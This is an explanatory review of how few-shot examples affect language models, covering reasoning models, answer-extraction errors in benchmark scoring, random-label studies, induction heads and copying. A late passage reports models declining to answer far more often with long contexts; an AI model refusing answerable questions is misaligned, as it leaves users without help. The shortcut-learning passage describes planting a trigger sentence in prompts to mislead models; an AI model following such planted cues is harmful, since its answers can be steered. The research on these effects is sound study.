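A reasoning model writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Developers train it to do this mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, software scores each attempt, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek used this method to train an experimental model, R1-Zero, from a base model. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes two rewards, one for correct answers and one for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model's responses grew longer as its performance improved. The responses were also hard to read and mixed several languages. To fix this, DeepSeek first trained the released model, R1, to imitate thousands of conversational solutions, then applied reinforcement learning and further training,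 as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains.

A reasoning model has already practised a way of working and a format during training, so examples in the prompt add less.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without examples

DeepSeek's researchers observed when testing R1 that few-shot prompting consistently lowered its performance, and they recommended describing the problem and the output format directly. Others have repeated this advice, including *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025), which advises against few-shot prompting because it "has been shown to degrade performance on complex tasks". DeepSeek's observation alone doesn't show whether examples made R1 reason badly or made its answers harder for software to read.

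Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) provide experimental support in *From Harm to Help*. They put R1's own high-quality solutions into prompts as examples and found that accuracy kept falling as they added more. But when a model first turned the solutions into general insights and then applied those to the new problem, it did better than with no examples. This method raised o1-mini's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition by 2.7% and GPT-4.1's by 14.0%. o1-mini is an early OpenAI reasoning model, while OpenAI doesn't class GPT-4.1 as one.

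R1 can also benefit greatly from ordinary examples. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.77% without examples to 91.29% with 30. Examples probably help more with this task than with mathematics because a mathematics problem already determines its answer, while the boundary between neighbouring levels of sentiment is partly a convention that the model can learn from examples.

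### Correct answers that software misread

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether examples improve mathematical reasoning or only the form of the answer. They used ordinary instruction-tuned models, not reasoning models in the sense above, and prompted them to reason step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The tests were GSM8K, with 1,319 school word problems, and MATH, with 5,000 harder competition problems. Every prompt asked for the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a box around it.

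The usual scoring software for GSM8K took the last number in the output as the answer, whether or not it was boxed. In one case the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the software recorded 12. This can happen whenever a model mentions another number after its answer. The examples in the few-shot prompts ended with "So the answer is" and the boxed number. A model that copied this ending put its answer last, so the software recorded it.

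Examples can therefore seem to improve reasoning when they only move the answer. If one ignores wrong answers that the software accepts by accident,

measured accuracy = share of problems solved × share of right answers read correctly

Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems with or without examples in the prompt, but the scoring software correctly reads 80% of its right answers without examples and 98% with them. Measured accuracy would then be 72% without examples and about 88% with them. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern. Few-shot prompts consistently beat zero-shot ones under the original scoring, but once the software read the number in the box, the zero-shot score rose above all the few-shot scores.

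That comparison is biased against few-shot prompting because the researchers corrected only the zero-shot score. It shows that the original zero-shot score was too low, not that zero-shot prompting was better. In later tests, they applied the correction to both kinds of prompt.

Software that accepts only boxed answers can create the same illusion. If a model often omits the box until it sees examples with one, the examples will seem to make it better at mathematics. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) found that missing boxes caused most extraction failures on MATH, well ahead of expressions the software couldn't interpret. For GSM8K, the paper's software used the last number in the output only if it found no explicit answer marker. Fewer than 0.1% of outputs remained unreadable.

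The choice of software can even reverse a result. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after reinforcement learning on 100 multiple-choice questions. It scored the same outputs with several answer extractors:

| Extractor | Change in accuracy after reinforcement learning (points) |
|---|---|
| The study's own fixed extractor | −19 |
| From Qwen2.5-Math | −16 |
| From MATH, boxed answers only | 0 |
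| From Open-Reasoner-Zero | +5 |

The MATH extractor gave both versions of the model a score of zero because neither wrote its answers in a box the extractor could read. On one set of questions, the study's own extractor could read 90% of the original model's answers but only 68% of the retrained model's, and it counted the rest as wrong. The 19-point drop is therefore mostly a drop in readable answers. This test had no few-shot condition, but counting unreadable answers as wrong could also distort a comparison between prompts.

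Unreadable answers are also more common in some models than in others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that its parser failed on 97.6% of one small model's answers to the ARC-Challenge science questions and none of the largest Gemma 3 model's. An average over many models can hide a few whose scores mostly reflect parsing failures.

### Reasoning scores after the correction

With corrected scoring for both prompts, examples rarely helped the stronger models. Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight examples from the training data, including random choice, similarity to the question and complexity of the solution. Accuracy was usually about the same as without examples, or lower. On GSM8K, some methods did better with four or six examples, by only about 0.2 points. On MATH, nearly all the few-shot prompts did worse.

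Three weaker or older models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B, still improved considerably with examples after the correction, so the gain didn't come only from where the answer appeared. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the examples supplied steps these models couldn't produce alone. Newer models have probably seen a great deal of worked mathematics in training.

Examples with more sophisticated solutions, written by R1 or by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, generally worked a little better than the traditional ones. In a few cases these examples beat the zero-shot prompt, as when the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 attempted MATH with six examples from Qwen2.5-Max.

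The researchers also altered the examples to find out which parts mattered. Under the original scoring on GSM8K, accuracy fell as they replaced the questions, then the working and finally the closing phrase with "xxx". Examples that kept only "So the answer is" still raised accuracy above the zero-shot level, but masking that phrase too removed the gain. The original scoring mixes format with reasoning, so the fall after masking the working could reflect either. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 models, replacing half the tokens or shuffling all the words usually did little harm.

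*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) found an early sign of this. Multiple-choice examples about common sense helped a model with arithmetic questions that were also multiple-choice, but helped much less with arithmetic questions that needed a different kind of answer. In both cases, telling the model to think step by step worked better than these examples.

Similar average scores don't mean that the examples had no effect. Cheng and colleagues compared the errors of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with no examples and with eight:

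| | Right with examples | Wrong with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right without examples | 1,045 | 91 |
| Wrong without examples | 92 | 91 |

Adding the examples corrected 92 answers but made 91 correct answers wrong. Accuracy therefore barely moved, from 86.1% to 86.2%, even though one answer in seven changed. The software always picked the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. The content of the examples may not explain them either, because Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's experiment with made-up words showed that irrelevant text can also change which questions a model gets right.

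All these scores depend on the final answer, which a model can get right despite a false step. GSM8K also supplies the facts needed for each problem. The results therefore can't establish whether examples lead a model to invent a name in a summary or change a date in a translation.

### Newer models

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested GPT-5 in a controlled comparison at different levels of reasoning. The model had to predict which of two research ideas would get better results. The aim was to see whether three examples could make up for the lack of task fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

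| Reasoning level | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.65 | 57.89 |
| Medium | 59.61 | 59.03 |
| High | 61.10 | 60.41 |

Without examples, raising the reasoning level from low to high added 3.45 points of accuracy, while adding examples changed accuracy by at most 0.69 points. The trend fits the view that examples become less useful as models reason more, but differences this small could be chance unless the test set was very large. The scores also don't separate format errors from content errors.

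*TextReasoningBench* (2026), a classification study, found a similar pattern with a larger effect. With four examples, Qwen3-8B's score on sorting news articles by topic rose by 7.75 points when it answered directly but by only 1.07 when it reasoned first. GPT-5.2 with reasoning gained 1.37 points on the same task, from 86.69 to 88.06. But examples made Qwen3-8B's direct answers worse on a test of sorting questions by type.

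Current models can learn a lot from examples when they can't reason at length. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three commercial models on tracking positions in a graph of fruit names. The researchers turned reasoning off (or to low for the Gemini model), listed the allowed answers and limited responses to 16 tokens. With 32 examples, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy. The instruction was to "complete the pattern", so the examples probably had to convey much of the task. Listing the allowed answers makes it less likely that the gain came from format alone.

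Good reasoning may also help a model use examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that reasoning models did better than other models of similar size when both received worked solutions. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues, because a reasoning model could beat an ordinary one with examples and still do better without them.

Correct examples can cause errors if they contain distractions. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) gave models eight solved logic problems as examples, then added irrelevant statements to those problems and shuffled their premises. The worked solutions and answers stayed correct. On hard questions, accuracy fell by up to 9.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, but by about 2% or less for stronger recent models. The paper compared cluttered examples with clean ones, so its results don't show whether clean examples are better than none.

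Models tested "without reasoning" may still reason. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to give only an answer, but the models answered at length a third of the time. The researchers then forced short answers by starting each response themselves and cutting it off after a few words. For the most accurate of the 36 models they tested, reasoning step by step added 2.7 points over the requested short answers and 16.0 points over the forced ones.

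Changing the baseline also reversed the measured effect of five examples in arithmetic. Examples that give only the answer may discourage a model from writing out working it would otherwise have used. If so, they could lower accuracy by shortening the response, even if they taught the model something useful. Researchers can avoid confusing these two effects by comparing response lengths across prompts.

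### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recommend

The three companies give different advice. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its o-series models, recommends trying a prompt without examples first. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers current Claude models, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends including examples in every prompt.

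| Company | When to use examples | How many | Main warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For reasoning models, only if needed, such as for complex output requirements | A few | Examples that don't match the instructions may produce poor results |
| Anthropic | To control the output, including with reasoning switched on | A few, with no exact number | Claude may pick up unintended patterns if the examples are too alike |
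| Google | Always | A few, with the best number found by experiment | Too many may make the model overfit, and inconsistent formatting may carry over |

OpenAI's advice depends on the model. For models in general, its *Prompt engineering* guide suggests a handful of varied examples. Its newest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, offers sample instructions for writing style, coding and finishing long tasks but doesn't discuss few-shot examples.

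Anthropic has become more cautious about recommending examples in prompts. It once advised using three to five and added "More examples = better performance". A version of its guide from earlier in 2026 still recommended three to five, but the current version does not. Anthropic has also warned that Claude 4.x models "pay very close attention to details in examples".

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that, for agents that use software tools, examples of tool use restrict what the company's newest models try, and it recommends designing clearer tools instead. Anthropic removed over 80% of the standing instructions for its coding agent with no measurable loss on its coding tests. This result doesn't isolate the effect of removing examples, because the company also removed rules and repeated instructions.

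These guides give the makers' advice and rarely include measurements. Published results support some of the advice better than the rest. The results of Cheng and colleagues support trying a prompt without examples first for mathematics. But examples raised R1's score on Amazon reviews by more than 14 points, so they are worth testing even when the results without them look acceptable.

The warnings have better support. In the election study, FLARE, a prefix in the examples probably caused many of the unreadable labels. OpenAI describes this kind of mismatch. InstructGPT's less faithful XSum summaries fit Anthropic's warning about unintended patterns. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) guarded against one such pattern by spreading the correct answers in its examples evenly over the letters A to D, so that the models wouldn't learn to prefer A.

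Google's advice to always include examples is too strong. Examples lowered accuracy for R1 in mathematics and for some fine-tuned translation models. Google's warning against using too many is more plausible, since Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly all its gain in news classification when the number of examples rose from five to eight.

Google's *Thinking prompting guide* recommends several examples for its reasoning models too, but the answer in its own illustration is doubtful. The prompt contains two example questions, with the answers "Mount Everest" and "Pacific Ocean", followed by a question about the world's longest river. The sample output, "Amazon River", matches the format exactly, but most reference works list the Nile as the longest, although some geographers dispute this. Google doesn't show what the model answered without the examples, so the examples may not have affected the choice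 of river.

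## How examples change a model's output

Across these cases, examples corrected the form of an answer more reliably than its content. This may be because models use examples mainly to recognise the task, and take the content from the new input and their training. But models can also copy words and imitate patterns from the examples, and the examples make the prompt longer. These explanations predict different errors, so the errors in each case give some evidence about which explanation applies.

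### Examples with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the examples in a prompt have to be correct. They gave language models classification and multiple-choice tasks from 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. They compared prompts with correctly labeled examples to prompts in which every label was replaced with a random one from the same set, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative".

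Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly every model, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Examples with only wrong labels still usually led to higher scores than no examples. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its improvement from examples on multiple-choice questions, but its classification performance fell by nearly 10%.

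Changes to other parts of the examples did more damage:

| Change to the examples | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Random English words in place of the labels | Fell by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label |
| Unrelated sentences in place of the inputs | Fell by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About as low as with no examples, or lower |

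The examples show which labels are possible and that each text is followed by a short label. A model may have already learned during training to tell good reviews from bad ones, so it doesn't need the examples for that.

If the same is true of writing sentences from database facts, examples should remove off-prompt errors but have little effect on the sentences' accuracy. This is roughly what happened with LLaMA on WebNLG, where its off-prompt errors disappeared and its conditional error rate barely changed.

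### When correct labels matter

The small average effect hides large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of correct labels, using 17 datasets. In its own set-up, accuracy fell by an average of 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, or about 31 points if every label was wrong. For GPT-J on a hate-speech dataset, the difference reached 80 points. Labels mattered little on tasks the model could barely do even with correct labels, so including such tasks in an average makes labels look less important.

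*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured both a model's final choice and the probability it gave to the correct label. Llama 2 70B gave the correct label a lower probability on all nine tasks when the examples had random labels instead of correct ones. For film reviews, the average log-likelihood was 0.51 lower. If the paper uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct label was about 1.7 times as high with correct labels in the examples as with random ones. A change of that size can leave the model's final choice the same, so accuracy alone may not reveal it.

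Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the earlier study found so little effect. It measured only the models' final choices. It mostly used 16 examples, and random labels do more harm with more examples. It included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and random labels affect larger models more. Some of its tasks may also have been too hard for the models to do much better than chance.

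They also built a task that no model could have seen in training, working out which of two researchers had written a private message. Llama 2 did significantly better than guessing once it had examples. Models can therefore learn a new relation between inputs and outputs from a prompt, at least when their training doesn't already supply one.

Examples less easily override what a model has already learned. One way to test this is to flip every label, so that "positive" always means "negative". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that only larger models could follow flipped labels. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell to the level of guessing but no lower, even when every label was wrong. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the flipped label in 51.6% of cases on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, about what guessing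 between two labels would produce. The paper also reports that no prediction matched both the true label and the flipped one, but with only two labels this is true of any model, so it isn't evidence of how these models work.

Fine-tuning changes how much a model relies on examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning weakened models' ability to follow flipped labels, and that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it. Min and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 trained on prompts that contained examples, and random labels lowered its score by less than one point. They suggest that this training taught the model to use the format of the examples and ignore the pairing of inputs with labels.

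The fine-tuned LLaMA in the WebNLG study had also trained on conversations that imitated few-shot prompts. If it had learned to ignore their content, that would explain why its error rate barely changed when the prompt contained three examples. But the LoRA query model had similar training and became less accurate with examples, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### From labels to generated text

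Min and colleagues did not test text generation, but suggested that correct outputs might be unnecessary there too. GLM-130B's translations are evidence against this. They got worse when the examples paired sentences with unrelated "translations", even though these were still in the right language.

Results for mathematics are more mixed. Min and colleagues describe later work in which examples that paired a problem with the working from a different one did much more harm than examples with wrong equations. Mistakes in an example may do less harm than an output unrelated to its input.

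Mistakes in an example could also matter more when it closely resembles the new input. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) chose examples by similarity and found that random labels significantly lowered performance on almost all of the datasets it analysed. Choosing similar examples greatly reduced the number of wrong database queries in the fan-fiction experiment, but anyone who uses that method has more reason to check that the examples are right.

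### Copying a sequence

A language model contains many attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes one type, the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If token A came right before token B earlier in the text, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next.

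Take this sequence, and treat each word as one token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mike | Mularkey | coaches | Mike |

The copying takes three steps:

1. An attention head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each position. Position 2 now holds "Mularkey" and the fact that "Mike" came before it.
2. At position 4, the induction head looks for an earlier position that came after "Mike". Position 2 matches.
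3. The head raises the probability of the token at position 2, so "Mularkey" becomes more likely to come next.

This requires no knowledge of Mike Mularkey, so it also works for made-up names. A model that turns database facts into sentences needs this ability because it has to reproduce unfamiliar names exactly.

The same process could explain why models on WebNLG wrote "Output text:" before their answers. In the few-shot prompt, a marker opened each of the model's earlier turns, and the label came soon after it. The marker appeared again before the new answer, so an induction head would have made the label more likely. The scores before and after cleaning are good evidence that the label came from the examples, but the role of induction heads is an inference, since the study didn't examine the models' internals.

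Other experiments show that induction heads can be necessary for learning from a prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on sequences of made-up tokens with all their induction heads switched off. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. This is strong evidence that induction heads matter for predicting artificial sequences, but it doesn't show that they cause factual errors in ordinary text.

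### Copying single tokens

Models can also favour a word without having seen the sequence that leads up to it. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put a short text in front of a question and measured how the probability of each possible next token changed. The table shows their examples for the question "What color are mangoes on the inside?"

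| Type of text | Text before the question | Token that became more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| False | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The effect appeared in all five models tested: GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, including an instruction-tuned one. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. A factual mistake in an example could therefore be more likely than a correct detail to reappear in an answer.

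These tokens typically started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the added text could raise them by a factor of 10 to 100. Even the largest increase gives only about 10%, so the right answer will often remain the most probable token. It did so on average in a test on capital cities with Llama 3.1 8B, even with a distracting sentence before the question. Software that always picks the most probable token, as in the WebNLG study, would usually have produced the same answer. Entrainment should matter more when the model gives several tokens similar probabilities, as it might when copying a long number.

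Related text can also help. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B's top continuations included "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came before the prompt, they included "Spanish". The added sentence showed what kind of answer was wanted, as a good few-shot example does, even though it didn't contain the answer.

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 among the model's 1,024. Adding a distracting sentence raised the distracting token's average rank among the possible next tokens from about 1,757th to about 38th. Switching off the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290th.

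Switching off these heads barely affected the model's ability to learn from examples. With five examples in the prompt, its accuracy on a translation test fell from 98.6% to 97.2%, counting an answer as correct if it was among the three most probable tokens. This suggests that one could reduce some unwanted copying without losing the benefit of examples. But different kinds of question involved different heads, and the ones switched off were involved in questions about capital cities. The heads that cause copying during translation might be harder to remove.

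Copying is a good explanation for the fine-tuned translation models that repeated text from their prompts and the models that answered every question with the sample value 0.1234. It explains Vicuna's inaccurate sentences much less well, because the errors Klettner describes include misplaced decimal points and reversed relations, not names from the examples. Someone with the original outputs could check whether the wrong numbers in answers appear in the three examples more often than expected by chance.

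### Shortcuts

A model can also pick up a pattern that the prompt's writer didn't intend. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted such patterns in prompts with four labelled reviews. They added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the reviews that had one of the two labels, then added it to new reviews whose correct answer was the other label. A model that judged only the opinions in the reviews would have ignored the added sentence.

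The table shows accuracy in percent on two sets of reviews, first with normal prompts and reviews and then with the planted sentence in both.

| Model | Film reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 90.1 → 68.3 | 90.1 → 40.3 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 86.1 → 58.8 | 89.3 → 30.7 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 93.5 → 69.9 | 89.0 → 39.8 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 96.0 → 62.3 | 92.3 → 57.7 |

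The sentence changed accuracy by less than 5 points when it appeared only in the examples or only in the new reviews. The large drops in accuracy therefore came from the link between the sentence and the label. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. The results on film reviews broadly support this, but on product reviews the largest model lost the least accuracy.

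A single example was enough to create a shortcut. In prompts with eight examples, the planted sentence did more damage when it appeared in one example than when it appeared in four. Writing style could also create a shortcut. When the reviews with one label were in Shakespearean English, the models tended to give that label to other reviews in the same style. Shortcuts based on style are more worrying in practice, because few people would notice that all their examples of one category came from the same writer.

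These were older base models choosing between two labels, so the results don't show how often current models copy patterns from examples when writing longer texts. The summarisation results suggest that such copying can occur, since InstructGPT's unsupported facts and GPT-4's shorter patient summaries both resembled the examples.

### Habits in the WebNLG examples

The examples in the WebNLG prompt may have led the model to depart from the wording of its source. The third example rewrites the date 2009-06-01 as 1 June 2009, which changes the order, drops the zero from the day and replaces the month number with a word. The second says that Alfred N. Phillips "worked at" the institution where he held office. Most readers would understand this, but holding an elected office is not quite the same as working somewhere.

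A model could learn from such examples that it may change numbers and loosely paraphrase relations. A strong model might do this only when the meaning stays the same, while a weaker one might change a number's value or state a false relation. That could explain some of Vicuna's extra inaccuracies.

This is only a hypothesis. The increase could be chance, and GPT-3.5-Turbo made slightly fewer errors with the same three examples. To test it, researchers could write a second set of examples about the same facts, keeping every date and relation as close to the source as possible. If the original examples cause the model to paraphrase loosely, it should alter fewer facts with the second set but make about as many omissions.

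The examples are less likely to have taught Vicuna to leave facts out, because their answers included every fact in their inputs. However, none of the examples had six or seven facts, as the largest WebNLG inputs do.

### Examples that always answer

If every example in a prompt contains an answer, a model might learn to always give one. It would then be more likely to invent an answer when the source doesn't contain the information. Including an example of declining to answer might prevent this.

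Two of the earlier cases are relevant to the idea, and neither supports it. In the SPICE test of database queries, the models wrote queries where the dataset's expected response was a request for clarification, but they also did so without examples. In FLARE, each of the twelve few-shot examples had one of the six labels for election manipulation, yet GPT-4 Turbo sometimes answered "None" with that prompt.

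Neither study was designed to test this. A proper test would mix questions whose answers are in a source with questions whose answers aren't, and compare three prompts: one without examples, one where every example gives an answer, and one where some examples show a refusal to answer. It should count both invented answers to the unanswerable questions and refusals to answer the others. Otherwise, a model that had only learned to refuse more often would look more truthful.

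### Examples of known and unknown facts

Examples may also help a model recall facts from its training. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, studied this in models fine-tuned to answer short questions such as whom a person married. They counted a fact as known if the original model gave the right answer at least once in many attempts, and as unknown otherwise. They then fine-tuned one copy of each model on known facts and another on the same number of unknown facts.

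Fine-tuning on unknown facts left the models much less accurate on new questions. The researchers then tested each model with no examples, with four examples of unknown facts, and with four examples of known facts. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 new questions answered correctly by the version of each model that had scored highest during training.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | No examples | Unknown facts as examples | Known facts as examples |
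|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unknown facts | 28.25 | 36.60 | 39.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Known facts | 40.30 | 41.45 | 41.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Unknown facts | 28.75 | 33.25 | 37.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Known facts | 39.20 | 39.45 | 39.80 |
| Mistral 7B | Unknown facts | 21.15 | 26.55 | 31.70 |
| Mistral 7B | Known facts | 36.05 | 33.80 | 31.40 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Unknown facts | 26.00 | 30.95 | 32.05 |
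| Mistral 7B Instruct | Known facts | 35.40 | 32.55 | 33.05 |

Examples of known facts helped more than examples of unknown facts in seven of the eight rows. But most of the benefit for Llama 3.1 8B came from having any examples. After fine-tuning on unknown facts, it gained 8.35 points from examples of unknown facts and only 2.5 more from examples of known facts. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for that extra gain runs from −0.5 to +5.5 points. The extra gain for Mistral 7B was 5.15 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

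Examples made both Mistral models less accurate when the models had been fine-tuned on known facts. This resembles what happened to the LoRA query model, which had also learned its task well. However, Gong and colleagues tried three sets of examples and reported the set that worked best for the models fine-tuned on unknown facts. That choice favours those models and may exaggerate their contrast with the models fine-tuned on known facts.

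They explain the gains by picturing a model's knowledge as a network of links between subjects and answers. Fine-tuning on known facts strengthens many links, while examples add some links temporarily. They also prove that examples narrow the gap between the two kinds of fine-tuned model. But the proof comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it assumes that the model trained on known facts already has more of the links that the examples add.

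The scores measure accuracy, not how often the models made things up. The software required an exact match, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct names in a different form, and examples could have raised the scores by showing the expected form. When the models wrote short biographies, examples increased the share of true claims little or not at all, so the results don't establish that examples of known facts prevent fabrication in longer texts. The explanation also hardly applies to WebNLG, where the prompt contains every fact the model needs.

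### The effect of a longer prompt

Adding examples also makes a prompt longer, which could change the output regardless of what the examples contain. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that unrelated chat turns in the prompt produced much of the improvement in honesty that truthful examples did.

The best evidence on how prompt length affects factual errors in current models comes from a study without few-shot examples. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures, so that models couldn't know its contents from training. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered questions about extracts from it. The extracts ranged from about 2,000 tokens to about 512,000 for two of the models and 128,000 for the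 others.

The models recalled facts almost perfectly from texts of up to about 64,000 tokens. With longer texts, some became much less accurate, depending on how the text was laid out. But when Eliav asked for facts that the text didn't contain, none of the 5,760 responses contained an invented answer.

Refusals instead became much more common with longer texts. When a question included a false statement about the text, Claude Haiku never declined to answer at 2,000 tokens but declined 90% of the time at 128,000. The absence of invented answers is therefore less impressive for the longest texts, since a model that refused every question would also invent no answers.

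A few short examples add only hundreds or thousands of tokens, so their length alone is unlikely to make current models invent facts. This is less certain for the models in the WebNLG study. LLaMA-7B had a context limit of only about 2,000 tokens, so three examples took up a larger share of it than they would in a current model. Eliav found that problems depended more on how close a model was to its limit than on the number of tokens.

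In some of the earlier cases, researchers compared equal numbers of different examples, which roughly controls for length. In Llama 3.1 70B's Khmer translations and in the fan-fiction queries, relevant examples gave much better results than the same number of less relevant ones.

Replacing examples with a longer list of instructions has limits too. Eliav had the same five models write short essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid. The models followed every rule in 59% to 94% of essays when there were 10 rules, but in at most 2% when there were 80. An instruction that rules out commentary and explains the input is much shorter than 80 rules, but turning every detail of a good example into a rule isn't practical.

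### Which explanations fit which cases

The table separates what researchers observed or tested in each case from the inferences about why it happened.

| Explanation | Case | Direct evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples identify the task | LLaMA and Vicuna stopped going off-prompt on WebNLG | The errors disappeared when the prompt had examples | The form of the examples mattered more than their content |
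| Examples show the answer format | School maths problems | Examples cut down to a closing phrase still raised the original score | None needed |
| Examples show how outputs relate to inputs | Translation by GLM-130B | Unrelated "translations" made its output worse | None needed |
| Models copy sequences | "Output text:" in WebNLG answers | Two models wrote unwanted text only when they had examples | Induction heads caused it |
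| Models copy from the prompt | Fine-tuned translation models | Outputs repeated text from the prompt | Induction heads or contextual entrainment caused it |
| Models imitate added facts | InstructGPT's summaries of BBC articles | Faithfulness fell when the prompt had examples | The unsupported facts in the examples caused the fall |
| Models imitate loose paraphrase | Vicuna's inaccurate sentences on WebNLG | None | The rewritten date and "worked at" led to altered facts |
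| Models learn to answer every time | SPICE and FLARE | The results do not fit this explanation | It might still apply to other tasks |
| Known facts help recall | Fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models | Accuracy was usually higher than with unknown facts as examples | Models also invent less |
| Extra examples distract a trained model | The LoRA query model | Most scores fell when the prompt had examples | The model had already learned the task, so the examples only biased its output |
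| A longer prompt causes errors | Khmer translation by Llama 3.1 70B | The same number of relevant examples did no harm | Length alone was not the cause |
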